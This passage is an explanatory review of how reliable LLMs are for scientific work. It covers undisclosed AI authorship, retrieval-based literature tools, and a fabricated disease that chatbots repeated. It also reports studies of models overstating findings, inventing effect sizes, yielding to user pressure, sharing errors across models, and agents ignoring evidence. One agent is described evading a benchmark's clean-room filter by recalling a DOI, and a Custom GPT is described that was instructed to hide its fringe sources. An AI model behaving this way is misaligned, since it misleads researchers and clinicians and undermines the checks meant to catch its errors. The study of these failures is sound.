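He and Bu also found that of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed AI help with the writing. In early 2023 only 0.01% of papers disclosed such help, and by the first quarter of 2025 the share had reached 0.43%. For that quarter, they estimated that about 40 papers used AI for every one that disclosed it. Some authors who disclosed nothing had probably followed the rules. Springer Nature, for example, exempts basic copy editing, and a few journals collect disclosures in a cover letter or submission form, which He and Bu could not see. Such exceptions would have to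 be very common to explain most of the gap.

He and Bu suggest that authors are unsure of the rules or afraid that reviewers will judge them harshly, and they call this a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that he would call it a lie. He wants publishers to remove vague exemptions such as "light editing", which would at least make it clear who is breaking the rules.

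### Papers produced largely by an agent

Under the same rules, the people who sign a paper are responsible for all of it even when a research agent has done most of the work. An author who used an LLM to polish a paper knows the study and can recognize a false sentence. Someone who asked an agent to choose the methods, run the analyses and write the report may know little more than a reader does, and so may be responsible for errors they could not have prevented.

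One response is to hold the signatories liable anyway, much as employers answer for their employees' work. This would encourage people to submit only what they can check, as long as they have a reputation or a position to lose. The company that built the agent could also share responsibility, but it does not choose the research question or decide to submit the paper. COPE and ICMJE place the responsibility on the authors.

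He and Bu welcome a different experiment, Stanford's Open Conference of AI Agents for Science, which requires an AI to be the first author. Readers can then see where the work came from, which few authors now disclose. But a ban or a lost deanship has no effect on a model, so a person or institution would still have to answer for the paper, and the first author's name would no longer show who that is.

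arXiv has not settled how authors should use such tools. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, there used to be a practical limit to how many papers a person could produce, and AI has made that limit uncertain. Boboris describes the cap of two papers a month as a stopgap while arXiv works out what the best practice should be for authors who use increasingly advanced AI.

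## Answers built on retrieved papers

Authors who must answer for an LLM's text can check it more easily if they supply the facts and leave only the wording to the model. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (2023), argue that scientists should use LLMs only in this way when the truth matters. They use "translation" to mean any conversion of accurate material from one form to another, such as bullet points into prose or data into code that draws a graph. "Zero-shot" means that the user chooses the source and the developers did not train the model specifically for it.

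In October 2023, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was asked to summarize the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It wrongly stated that processing personal data requires explicit consent. It was then given a list of facts from the UK's data protection regulator and asked for a two-paragraph summary. This time it correctly described consent as one of several legal grounds. Someone who knew nothing about the law could check this second summary against the list.

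The method yields true text if the source is true and the conversion is faithful. Mittelstadt and colleagues admit that the conversion can still introduce errors. For example, an LLM that writes code for an obscure software library may call functions that don't exist unless the user also supplies the library's documentation. They also accept that their rule limits what LLMs can contribute to knowledge. The method saves little work in a literature review, because much of the effort goes into finding and judging the papers.

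In retrieval, software finds documents that seem relevant to a question and gives them to the model, which uses them to answer instead of relying on memory alone. But the user no longer chooses the sources and may never look at them.

### How OpenScholar finds and cites papers

OpenScholar is a retrieval system for scientific literature, built mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Asai, He and colleagues described it in *OpenScholar* (2024), and *Nature* published the final paper in February 2026. They express the basic design in one line:

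y, C = G(x, R(x, D))

Here x is the question and D is a datastore of papers. The retriever R picks passages relevant to x from D, and the LLM G uses them to write an answer y with citations C.

The datastore holds 45 million open-access papers. The team cut them into blocks of 250 words and added the paper's title to each block, which gave 234 million passages. A neural network turned every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects have similar vectors.

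When a user asks a question, the same network turns it into a vector, and the software fetches the 100 passages whose vectors are closest. An LLM also suggests keywords for a search of the Semantic Scholar catalogue, which adds at most ten papers per keyword, ranked by citation count. A web search of academic sites adds ten more results.

The network processed the passages before anyone asked the question, so some retrieved passages are on the right subject but do not help answer the question. A second network, the reranker, therefore reads each passage together with the question and scores the passage for relevance. OpenScholar keeps the highest-scoring passages, with at most three from any one paper, and gives some extra weight to highly cited papers.

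The LLM then writes a draft in which each citation marker points to one of these passages. It writes up to three comments on the draft, such as a note that the answer covers only one type of task. If the LLM comments that material is missing, the system searches again before the LLM revises the text. Finally, the LLM looks for claims that still need a citation and inserts citations to the retrieved passages.

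A model is more likely to give the right number when it has a retrieved passage, just as it is when results are pasted in. The cited paper also exists, because each citation marker stands for a stored passage. The final step is less reassuring, because OpenScholar writes the claim first and then looks for a citation, as Bender, Bergstrom and West complained that LLMs do. But it can choose only among passages it has already retrieved.

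To test OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues collected 2,967 questions from experts in four fields, and 208 long answers that took the experts about an hour each to write. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as the experts', while GPT-4o, when it answered without retrieving papers, invented citations 78% to 90% of the time. In the mental-health reviews described earlier, GPT-4o invented only a fifth of its citations, perhaps because those reviews depended less on recent papers.

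In these tests, retrieval improved the correctness of answers much less than their traceability. The published version scored 6.1% higher than GPT-4o and 5.5% higher than PaperQA2, another retrieval system, according to Nature Asia's *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026).

Sixteen scientists also compared the systems' answers with ones that experts had written. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it used a small model trained for the task, and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o. They preferred the answers from GPT-4o without retrieval only 32% of the time, mainly because those answers covered too little. Readers can judge coverage fairly quickly, but they usually have to open a paper to notice that an answer misreports it.

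OpenScholar ranks passages by relevance and citations, and no step in the process tests whether a paper's findings are right.

### False sources

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by too much blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints, whose lead author had a name that translates as "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

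Osmanovic Thunström lists more of the clues in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The university and city listed for the paper's author did not exist. The methods section stated that the entire paper was made up, including its 50 participants. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*.

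In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, and others were about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, she first got common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and bixonimania came up after she had ruled those out.

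She attributes the result to the web pages that developers collect for training. But a model's training text usually ends months before its release, so answers given in April 2024 more likely came from a live web search. A search for an invented word can return only pages that repeat the invention, and a faithful summary of those pages is false. Nobody has published a count of how many conversations led to a mention of the disease, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

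Three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as genuine sources in Springer Nature's peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, according to Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026). Their article presented bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal later retracted the article, and the newsletter aicentral reports that it did so only after an inquiry from *Nature*. The preprint server has also removed both preprints.

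A program that checks whether references exist would have passed these citations, because the preprints were real documents, but anyone who read the methods section would have rejected them. Osmanovic Thunström thinks that the authors let an AI tool compile their references. She also thinks that the peer-reviewed article made chatbots more likely to present the disease as real. This is plausible, but she gives no measurements. In 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as probably made up, and a few days later it described the disease as real, according to Futurism.

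Bixonimania had no genuine literature to contradict it. Collins and colleagues chose two physics topics that have one, and instructed a model to ignore it. They built two Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up with documents and instructions. Both ran on the model GPT-5.1. One received ten papers on the fine structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism, and the other received ten on gravitational waves. All the papers came from viXra, an archive for work outside mainstream physics.

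The instructions told the model to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and nobody had to retrain the model.

Two physicists on the team wrote the questions and marked the answers out of ten. One question was whether a formula could express the fine structure constant in terms of the Madelung constant, which describes electrical forces in crystals. Ordinary ChatGPT answered that no such relationship is known and received 7 and 8. The Custom GPT with the viXra papers on the constant presented an exact formula and received 0 from both. The Custom GPT with the papers on gravitational waves stated that the waves are real but are not ripples in spacetime, and received 1 and 0.

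The marks show that a fluent answer can be faithful to its documents and still be completely wrong. They don't show that a few fringe papers among ordinary search results would mislead the model, because the instructions required it to answer this way. The instructions also suppressed the references, so a user who did not know how Collins and colleagues had set up the system could not easily have found out that the answers were wrong.

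Collins and colleagues also asked several LLMs to write a journal article about a supposed discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together. This was in effect a conversion task with a false source. A neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models' answers mentioned this. None mentioned that LIGO could not have detected such a system, because its signal's frequency is too low. Mittelstadt and colleagues would say that the user should have vetted the finding first, but retrieval systems give users little reason to do so.

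### From "worked in this trial" to "works"

A summary of a sound paper can be wrong if it claims more than the paper does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, give the example of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial's investigators concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg "was superior to placebo" at controlling blood sugar through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. They added that it did not affect body mass index. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized this as a claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

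The change from "was superior" to "is effective" turns a result about the participants into a claim about young people with the disease in general. Without "through 26 weeks", the claim also seems to cover years of treatment, and without the doses it could apply to any dose. The word "safe" does not appear in the conclusion, and "treatment option" suggests that doctors should consider prescribing the drug. If a later trial found that the benefit disappeared after two years, the investigators' sentence would still be true, but the summary would need correcting.

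Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles, and looked for three changes of this kind. A summary might replace particular participants or quantities with a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", which linguists call a generic. It might also move a result from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into a recommendation.

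Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion by these criteria. The table shows the share of summaries of those abstracts that contained one. The prompt for the right-hand column also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
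| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made every model in the table worse except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may encourage it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, helped. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7.

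Experts broadened the findings less than the models did. For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared LLM summaries with ones that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the LLM summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as nearly five times as likely, but odds are p/(1 − p) for a probability p, so the ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 40% of the specialists' summaries contained a broad conclusion, the odds would be 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives 3.23, which corresponds to 76% of the LLM summaries, a large difference but less than double.

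Whether all these changes are errors is debatable. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, argues that what counts as a mistake depends on what one thinks summaries are for. A patient wants to know whether a drug works, and a past-tense sentence about a sample doesn't quite answer that. Peters and Chin-Yee agree that broad conclusions are sometimes justified, and they did not judge whether the evidence supported each one. Some of their examples are mild. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats, and the summary only changed this to the present tense. Their percentages therefore measure departures from the source, not false statements. But someone who asks only for a summary has a right to expect the paper's own conclusion, and the dulaglutide example shows how much a summary can leave out.

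Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that part of the cause is raters' preference for confident answers during training. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that two leading LLMs also interpret generics more broadly than scientists do. If a researcher writes "the drug improves sleep" and means only the patients in the study, a model may restate it as a claim about nearly everyone.

The models in the table are old, but newer ones also overstate results when they combine many papers. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole justifies. For each main claim in a report, one LLM agent searched the cited documents for support and another for limits and counterevidence. An LLM judge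 then scored the claim from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

On one set of 65 research questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's claims scored 3 or more, which the team counts as materially smoothed. The share was 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures are better for comparing systems than as absolute rates, because one of the human annotators, who scored 73 of the claims, agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

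One report claimed that three techniques for speeding up LLMs would together keep very large models fast. The sources had tested the techniques separately, and none had shown that the benefits add up. Checking each part of the claim against its citation would not reveal the problem, because each part has support.

The models may have missed many qualifications because they rarely opened the papers they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. The instructions alone did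 no harm, unlike the request for accuracy that backfired in 2025, perhaps because the instructions were more specific or the models were better.

### Conclusions drawn from many studies

Doctors often need to know what all the studies of a treatment show together. To find out, researchers conduct systematic reviews, in which they search for every relevant study, judge its quality and weigh the results. Many regard the collection of reviews published by Cochrane, an international organization, as the best available. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) used this collection to build a benchmark called SciConBench, which had grown to 9,214 questions by October 2026. An LLM turned each review's stated objectives into a question, and the review's conclusions serve as the answer.

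To score an AI's answer, software splits it into atomic facts, which are statements that each contain a single piece of information. An LLM judge labels each fact as supported by the review, contradicted by it, or neither. If the answer has n facts, of which the review supports s and contradicts c, then

precision = (s / n) · (1 − c / n)

Recall measures how complete the answer is. It is the share of the facts in the authors' conclusions that the answer also contains. The F1 score combines the two measures:

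F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains ten facts, and the review supports six and contradicts two. Its precision is the share supported times the share not contradicted, 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. If it covers four of the eight facts in the authors' conclusions, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.49. The two facts that the review neither supports nor contradicts lower the precision even if they are true.

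An agent with web access could look up the Cochrane review, so Jung and colleagues also tested agents in a "clean room". There, software removes Cochrane's pages from search results, along with anything published after the review and any result whose title mentions Cochrane or matches the review's. It also filters out web pages that contain the word "Cochrane". The team still had to close loopholes. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced one review's DOI from memory and used it to fetch the article through another database.

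The main test used 268 questions from reviews published after the tested models' training data ended. The table gives average F1 scores for six of the eight systems. The two OpenAI systems with "deep research" in their names are agents built to search widely and write reports.

| System | From memory | Open web | Clean room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
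| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

The best clean-room score was 0.337. The lowest came from DR Tulu, an open system that Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes as an extension of OpenScholar's approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same with clean-room search as it did from memory, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower, so searching for individual studies did little to improve their conclusions. This may be partly because the filter can also remove useful papers that merely cite a Cochrane review. However, in a manual check of 150 search results and pages, about 93% of the blocked material revealed all or part of the answer.

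An F1 of 0.337 does not mean that a third of an answer is right. The authors' own conclusions score 0.95 when submitted as an answer, but no independent experts took the test, and a second team of reviewers might score much lower because they emphasized other outcomes. The labels also depend partly on judgment. Two doctors who labelled the same facts for precision agreed on 69% of them, and the LLM judge's labels matched each doctor's about as often.

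Newer models do better. Jung and colleagues report that GPT-6.1 Sol reached a clean-room F1 of 0.411, but no model exceeded 0.49 on precision, recall or F1. The SciConBench website now tests the latest model from each of seven leading labs every month, on a fixed set of questions and on newly published reviews. New reviews matter because a model may have learned the conclusions of older ones in training.

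Most of the errors arose after the agents had found their sources. In 18 of the 20 logs the team examined in detail, the agent misused the evidence, for example by overstating findings described in the sources as very uncertain, or by inventing effect sizes that appeared in none of the retrieved documents. Six of the logs contained errors in searching for or selecting sources. Some answers in the wider test reported a treatment's effect in the wrong direction.

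Depending on the system and setting, 45% to 84% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. These percentages depend heavily on the length of the conclusions. If each of 15 facts had a 5% chance of contradicting the review, 54% of conclusions would contain at least one contradiction. Mistakes by the LLM judge add up in the same way. Even so, a single reversed effect could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

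Doctors can legitimately look up an existing Cochrane review, so Jung and colleagues tested three widely used tools without blocking access to the reviews. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, scored 0.522, Google's AI Overview 0.384 and its AI Mode 0.361. At least half of each tool's answers contradicted the review on at least one point. Jung and colleagues blame poor synthesis, since the reviews were available online. But a tool may not open a review it can access, as Singha Roy and colleagues found with other systems. A doctor who knows the review's title can check the answer against the authors' conclusions, which are usually one paragraph long.

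## Detecting errors by comparing a model's own answers

A reader with no source to check an answer against can still ask the model the same question again. When a model lacks a fact, it tends to give a different plausible answer each time, so disagreement among its answers is a warning sign. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and many later detectors build on it. The two-answer check that cut error rates on SimpleQA is a simpler version.

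The measure targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, statements that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that an irrelevant factor such as the software's random draw can change them. For example, when the researchers asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right answer, the protein variant KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave G12D.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

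The researchers had each model answer a question ten times and then sorted the answers into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. GPT-3.5 made this judgment from the question and the two answers. The question matters because "Paris" is not a claim by itself, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence. The semantic entropy is then

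H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. Researchers can get this by adding up the model's own probabilities for the answers in the group. If they don't have those probabilities, they can use the group's share of the ten answers, which worked about as well.

Suppose seven of ten answers to the sotorasib question name G12C, two name G12D and one names a different protein. Then H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. If all ten answers have different meanings, H is ln 10, or about 2.30. If they all mean the same thing, H is 0, whether they are right or wrong, because the method compares the answers only with one another.

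Comparing the wording instead would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three answers. Ten phrasings of one correct fact would then score 2.30, the same as ten unrelated guesses. Grouping by meaning avoids this, but it can split answers that a reader would accept as the same. When a model dated the launch of a British satellite service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method put these in separate groups, because the full date entails the year but not the reverse, and wrongly flagged the answer.

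Longer texts need an extra step because two versions of a paragraph may cover different facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, the software split each text into single claims and had an LLM write questions that each claim would answer. It then collected three new answers to each question and averaged the entropies.

### How well it works

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, including one from the life sciences, with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.790. The entropy of the wording scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on labelled examples to predict errors from the model's internal states scored 0.687, and did worse on kinds of question not in its training examples. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, which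 is useful in research, where the right answers are often unknown.

A later retest supports these results but makes them less impressive. Many studies of detectors had marked an answer as right if it shared enough words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) instead used GPT-4o mini as the marker, after finding that it agreed with human markers far better. The AUC of one detector, based on how improbable the model's own tokens were, then fell from 0.85 to 0.58 on one set of questions. Semantic entropy held up better, averaging 0.76 and 0.71 for two small models. But wrong answers also tended to be longer, and when the prompts included example answers, the average length of a model's answers detected errors almost as well as semantic entropy did, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.71 compared with 0.77 and 0.73.

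Sampling ten answers and comparing them is also slow and takes a lot of computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a successor that takes less computation, the semantic entropy probe. This small classifier estimates the entropy from the model's internal states, so the model has to answer only once. Similar probes now work on long texts.

### Errors that repeat

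Like the two-answer check, semantic entropy misses stable errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this from the start. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly the method fails on these errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's standard answer. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied, using questions on school-level science and trivia.

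On varying errors, semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and the questions. On repeated errors, its AUC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. A score below 0.5 means the wrong answers tended to look more certain than the right ones. The low scores are partly a result of how Tan and colleagues defined repeated errors, which they selected for not varying. But detectors that need only one answer also did worse on these errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a classifier that used the model's internal states scored 0.92 on varying errors and 0.79 on repeated ones.

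Larger models do not solve this problem. Across nine models from two families, varying errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* adds that errors which persist when the question is reworded are much harder to correct with existing methods. It calls these errors "confabulation", which is nearly the opposite of Farquhar's usage.

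A model can also become consistent because of what it has already written. Once an invented claim is in the text, the following sentences have to fit it, which leaves fewer plausible continuations. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) studied long answers by small open models of up to 8 billion parameters. False claims that directly followed another false claim were nearly four times as numerous as the first false claims in each run, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. A detector that catches the first invention in a paragraph may therefore miss most of the rest.

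*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with 50 answers per question in each run. For 77% of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Part of GPT-4.1's consistency came from the position of the options. When Ding reordered them, its most common answer had the same content for only 56% of the questions tested. Newer models get many more such questions right, so 48% is not a current error rate. Agreement correlated with correctness under every condition Ding tested, but only at 0.20 to 0.59.

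### Stable answers in data analysis

*When Stability Fails*, the March 2026 study in which LLMs selected genes from a fixed table, also measured how consistent their answers were. The table listed genes measured in lung cancer samples. For each gene, it gave the size of the difference in activity between two types of tissue and an adjusted p-value, where a lower value means stronger evidence that the difference is real. In one task, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had to choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Each model returned the same list in all ten runs.

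The study compared the lists with a statistical reference by means of the Jaccard index, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Gemini's list scored 1.00, GPT-5.2's 0.14 and Claude's 0.00. Two lists of 20 genes with a score of 0.14 share only five.

Two features of the test make this result less damning. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which makes identical runs likely regardless of the answer's quality. The models were also instructed to consider both the size of the difference and the statistical evidence, but the reference ranked genes by adjusted p-value alone, so GPT-5.2's list may have been a reasonable answer to the question it received.

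Another task is better evidence because it had a single right answer. The models had to list every gene with an adjusted p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, and there were 35. GPT-5.2 scored 0.47, Gemini 0.28 and Claude 0.00, and repeated runs typically gave the same output. Gemini's list contained all 35 genes, so its low score implies that it also contained about 90 that did not qualify. Ten more runs of Gemini would probably have repeated this error. A spreadsheet filter would have produced the correct list in seconds.

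After a change in wording, Gemini's new top 20 shared only three genes with its old one. GPT-5.2 kept 17, and Claude's list did not change. However, one version asked for a balance of effect size and evidence, and the other put effect size first, so a model that followed the instructions should have changed its list. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether models are inconsistent. It does show why rewording a question, or altering the data, can be more informative than repeating it. The top 20 depended on the choice of criterion, which ten runs of the same prompt would not have revealed.

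### Challenging the answer

Many users ask the model whether it is sure, or propose another answer, instead of repeating the question. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) examined how ten models respond to such challenges on four-option questions. The next message suggested a wrong option if the model's first answer was right, and the right option if it was wrong. The table shows six of the models, and its last column is the second rate divided by the first.

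| Model | Left a right answer after a wrong suggestion | Accepted a correct suggestion | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4% | 82.2% | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 2.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | 0.7 |

If a user proposes an answer and the model gives up its own, the odds that the proposal is right rise by roughly this ratio, provided that one of the two answers is right. A change of answer was good evidence for the proposal with GPT-4o but no evidence with SmolLM3-3B, because SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion. Some models also changed their answers under pressure that contained no information. Gemma3-4B abandoned right answers 36.5 percentage points more often when the message claimed that an authority disagreed than when it only expressed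 doubt.

All of these models are old or small, and current ones may behave differently. But the ones tested differ so much that a user can't interpret a changed answer without knowing how readily that model changes its answers when challenged.

### Asking another model

Comparing a model's answers with those of another company's model can miss errors, because both may make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models agree in this way more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

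If the errors of N models have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula estimates how many independent votes they are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation (ρ) between models was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would hardly help, because the number of effective votes can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. A few of these errors are debatable, because some sentences were ambiguous and the right answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people.

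Nee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.285 among seven models, which made them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. For 99.8% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Taking the most common answer gave only 88.6%, below the best single model's 95.3%. Weighting each model's vote by its record on other questions raised the result to 96.2%.

Voting cannot produce the right answer when every model in a group gets a question wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, all the models tested failed 12.7% of the time. Multiple-choice tests tend to hide these failures, because in a large group at least one model is likely to pick the right option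 by luck.

When one model checks another, the worst outcome is that both accept a false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the share of false claims for which this happens as

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each model accepts by itself. If these are 10% and 5%, independent models would both accept 0.5% of false claims, but models whose errors overlapped completely would both accept 5%.

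The formula also explains why choosing a checker from another family helped so little in their tests of 15 open models. With classifiers that read the models' internal states, the correlation fell from 0.36 for models of the same family to 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Much of the overlap comes from the term p₁p₂, which depends only on how accurate the two models are. A more accurate checker is therefore usually a better choice than one that merely comes from a different company.

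Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without knowing the truth by also asking the models about the opposite claim. If two models both accept that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and both accept that it is larger, they share an error, because one of those claims must be false. In the models' text answers on three of the test sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The test could guarantee that at least 2% to 11% were false. It misses cases where both models accept a false claim and reject its opposite, because those answers are consistent.

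Checking answers against a second model seems more promising. Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another family repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which one of their models had repeated an error. Ding, however, found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions that both missed, when about 38% would be expected by chance. Unlike Ding's figure, Tan's includes questions that the second model got right. A second model often avoids the first one's error, but when it also fails, it tends to give the same wrong answer. Disagreement between two models is therefore a good reason to investigate, but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Tan and colleagues also found that adding a second model's internal states to the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B raised its score on repeated errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

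### Errors within reach of these checks

All of these checks work best on rare details that a model has to guess, such as the function of a little-studied protein. They work badly when something leads the model to repeat the same error, such as a misconception in the training text, a misreading of the task or a false document that it receives each time. A model that finds only the bixonimania preprints in its search will probably describe the disease in much the same way ten times, giving a semantic entropy near zero.

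Suppose that a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, and that 100 of these errors vary from run to run while the other 100 are stable. A check flags 80 of the varying errors, none of the stable ones and 80 of the 800 right answers. Half of the 160 flagged answers are wrong, so they are worth checking by hand. But 120 of the 840 answers that pass are also wrong, an error rate of about 14%, compared with 20% before the check. If better training turned all the varying errors into right answers, the same check would flag 90 right answers and no wrong ones.

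## How research agents treat the evidence they collect

An experiment can expose an error that a model repeats every time it answers. Research agents can run experiments, so in principle they could catch mistakes that comparing answers would miss. But they would have to change their minds when a result contradicts them. In April 2026 N. M. Anoop Krishnan of the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, Kevin Jablonka of Friedrich Schiller University Jena and their colleagues released a large study of whether agents do this. They examined 619 traces step by step. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. In 68% of the traces the agent ignored evidence at least once, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

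The full study covered more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. The agents identified metal ions in a solution, worked out molecular structures from spectra, planned chemical syntheses and inferred the wiring of hidden resistor networks. They also operated an atomic force microscope, ran molecular simulations, built models of catalyst surfaces and trained programs to predict the properties of materials. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Each ran in two scaffolds. A scaffold is the software that prompts a model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. One had the model write out its reasoning before each action, and the other only let it call tools.

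The agents did very well when the task was mainly to carry out a procedure, such as setting up a simulation. They did much worse in domains where they had to form and reject hypotheses. There, the chance that four attempts at the same task would all succeed was below 10%. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate was at most about 56%, since 0.56⁴ is about 0.10.

### From a trace to a graph

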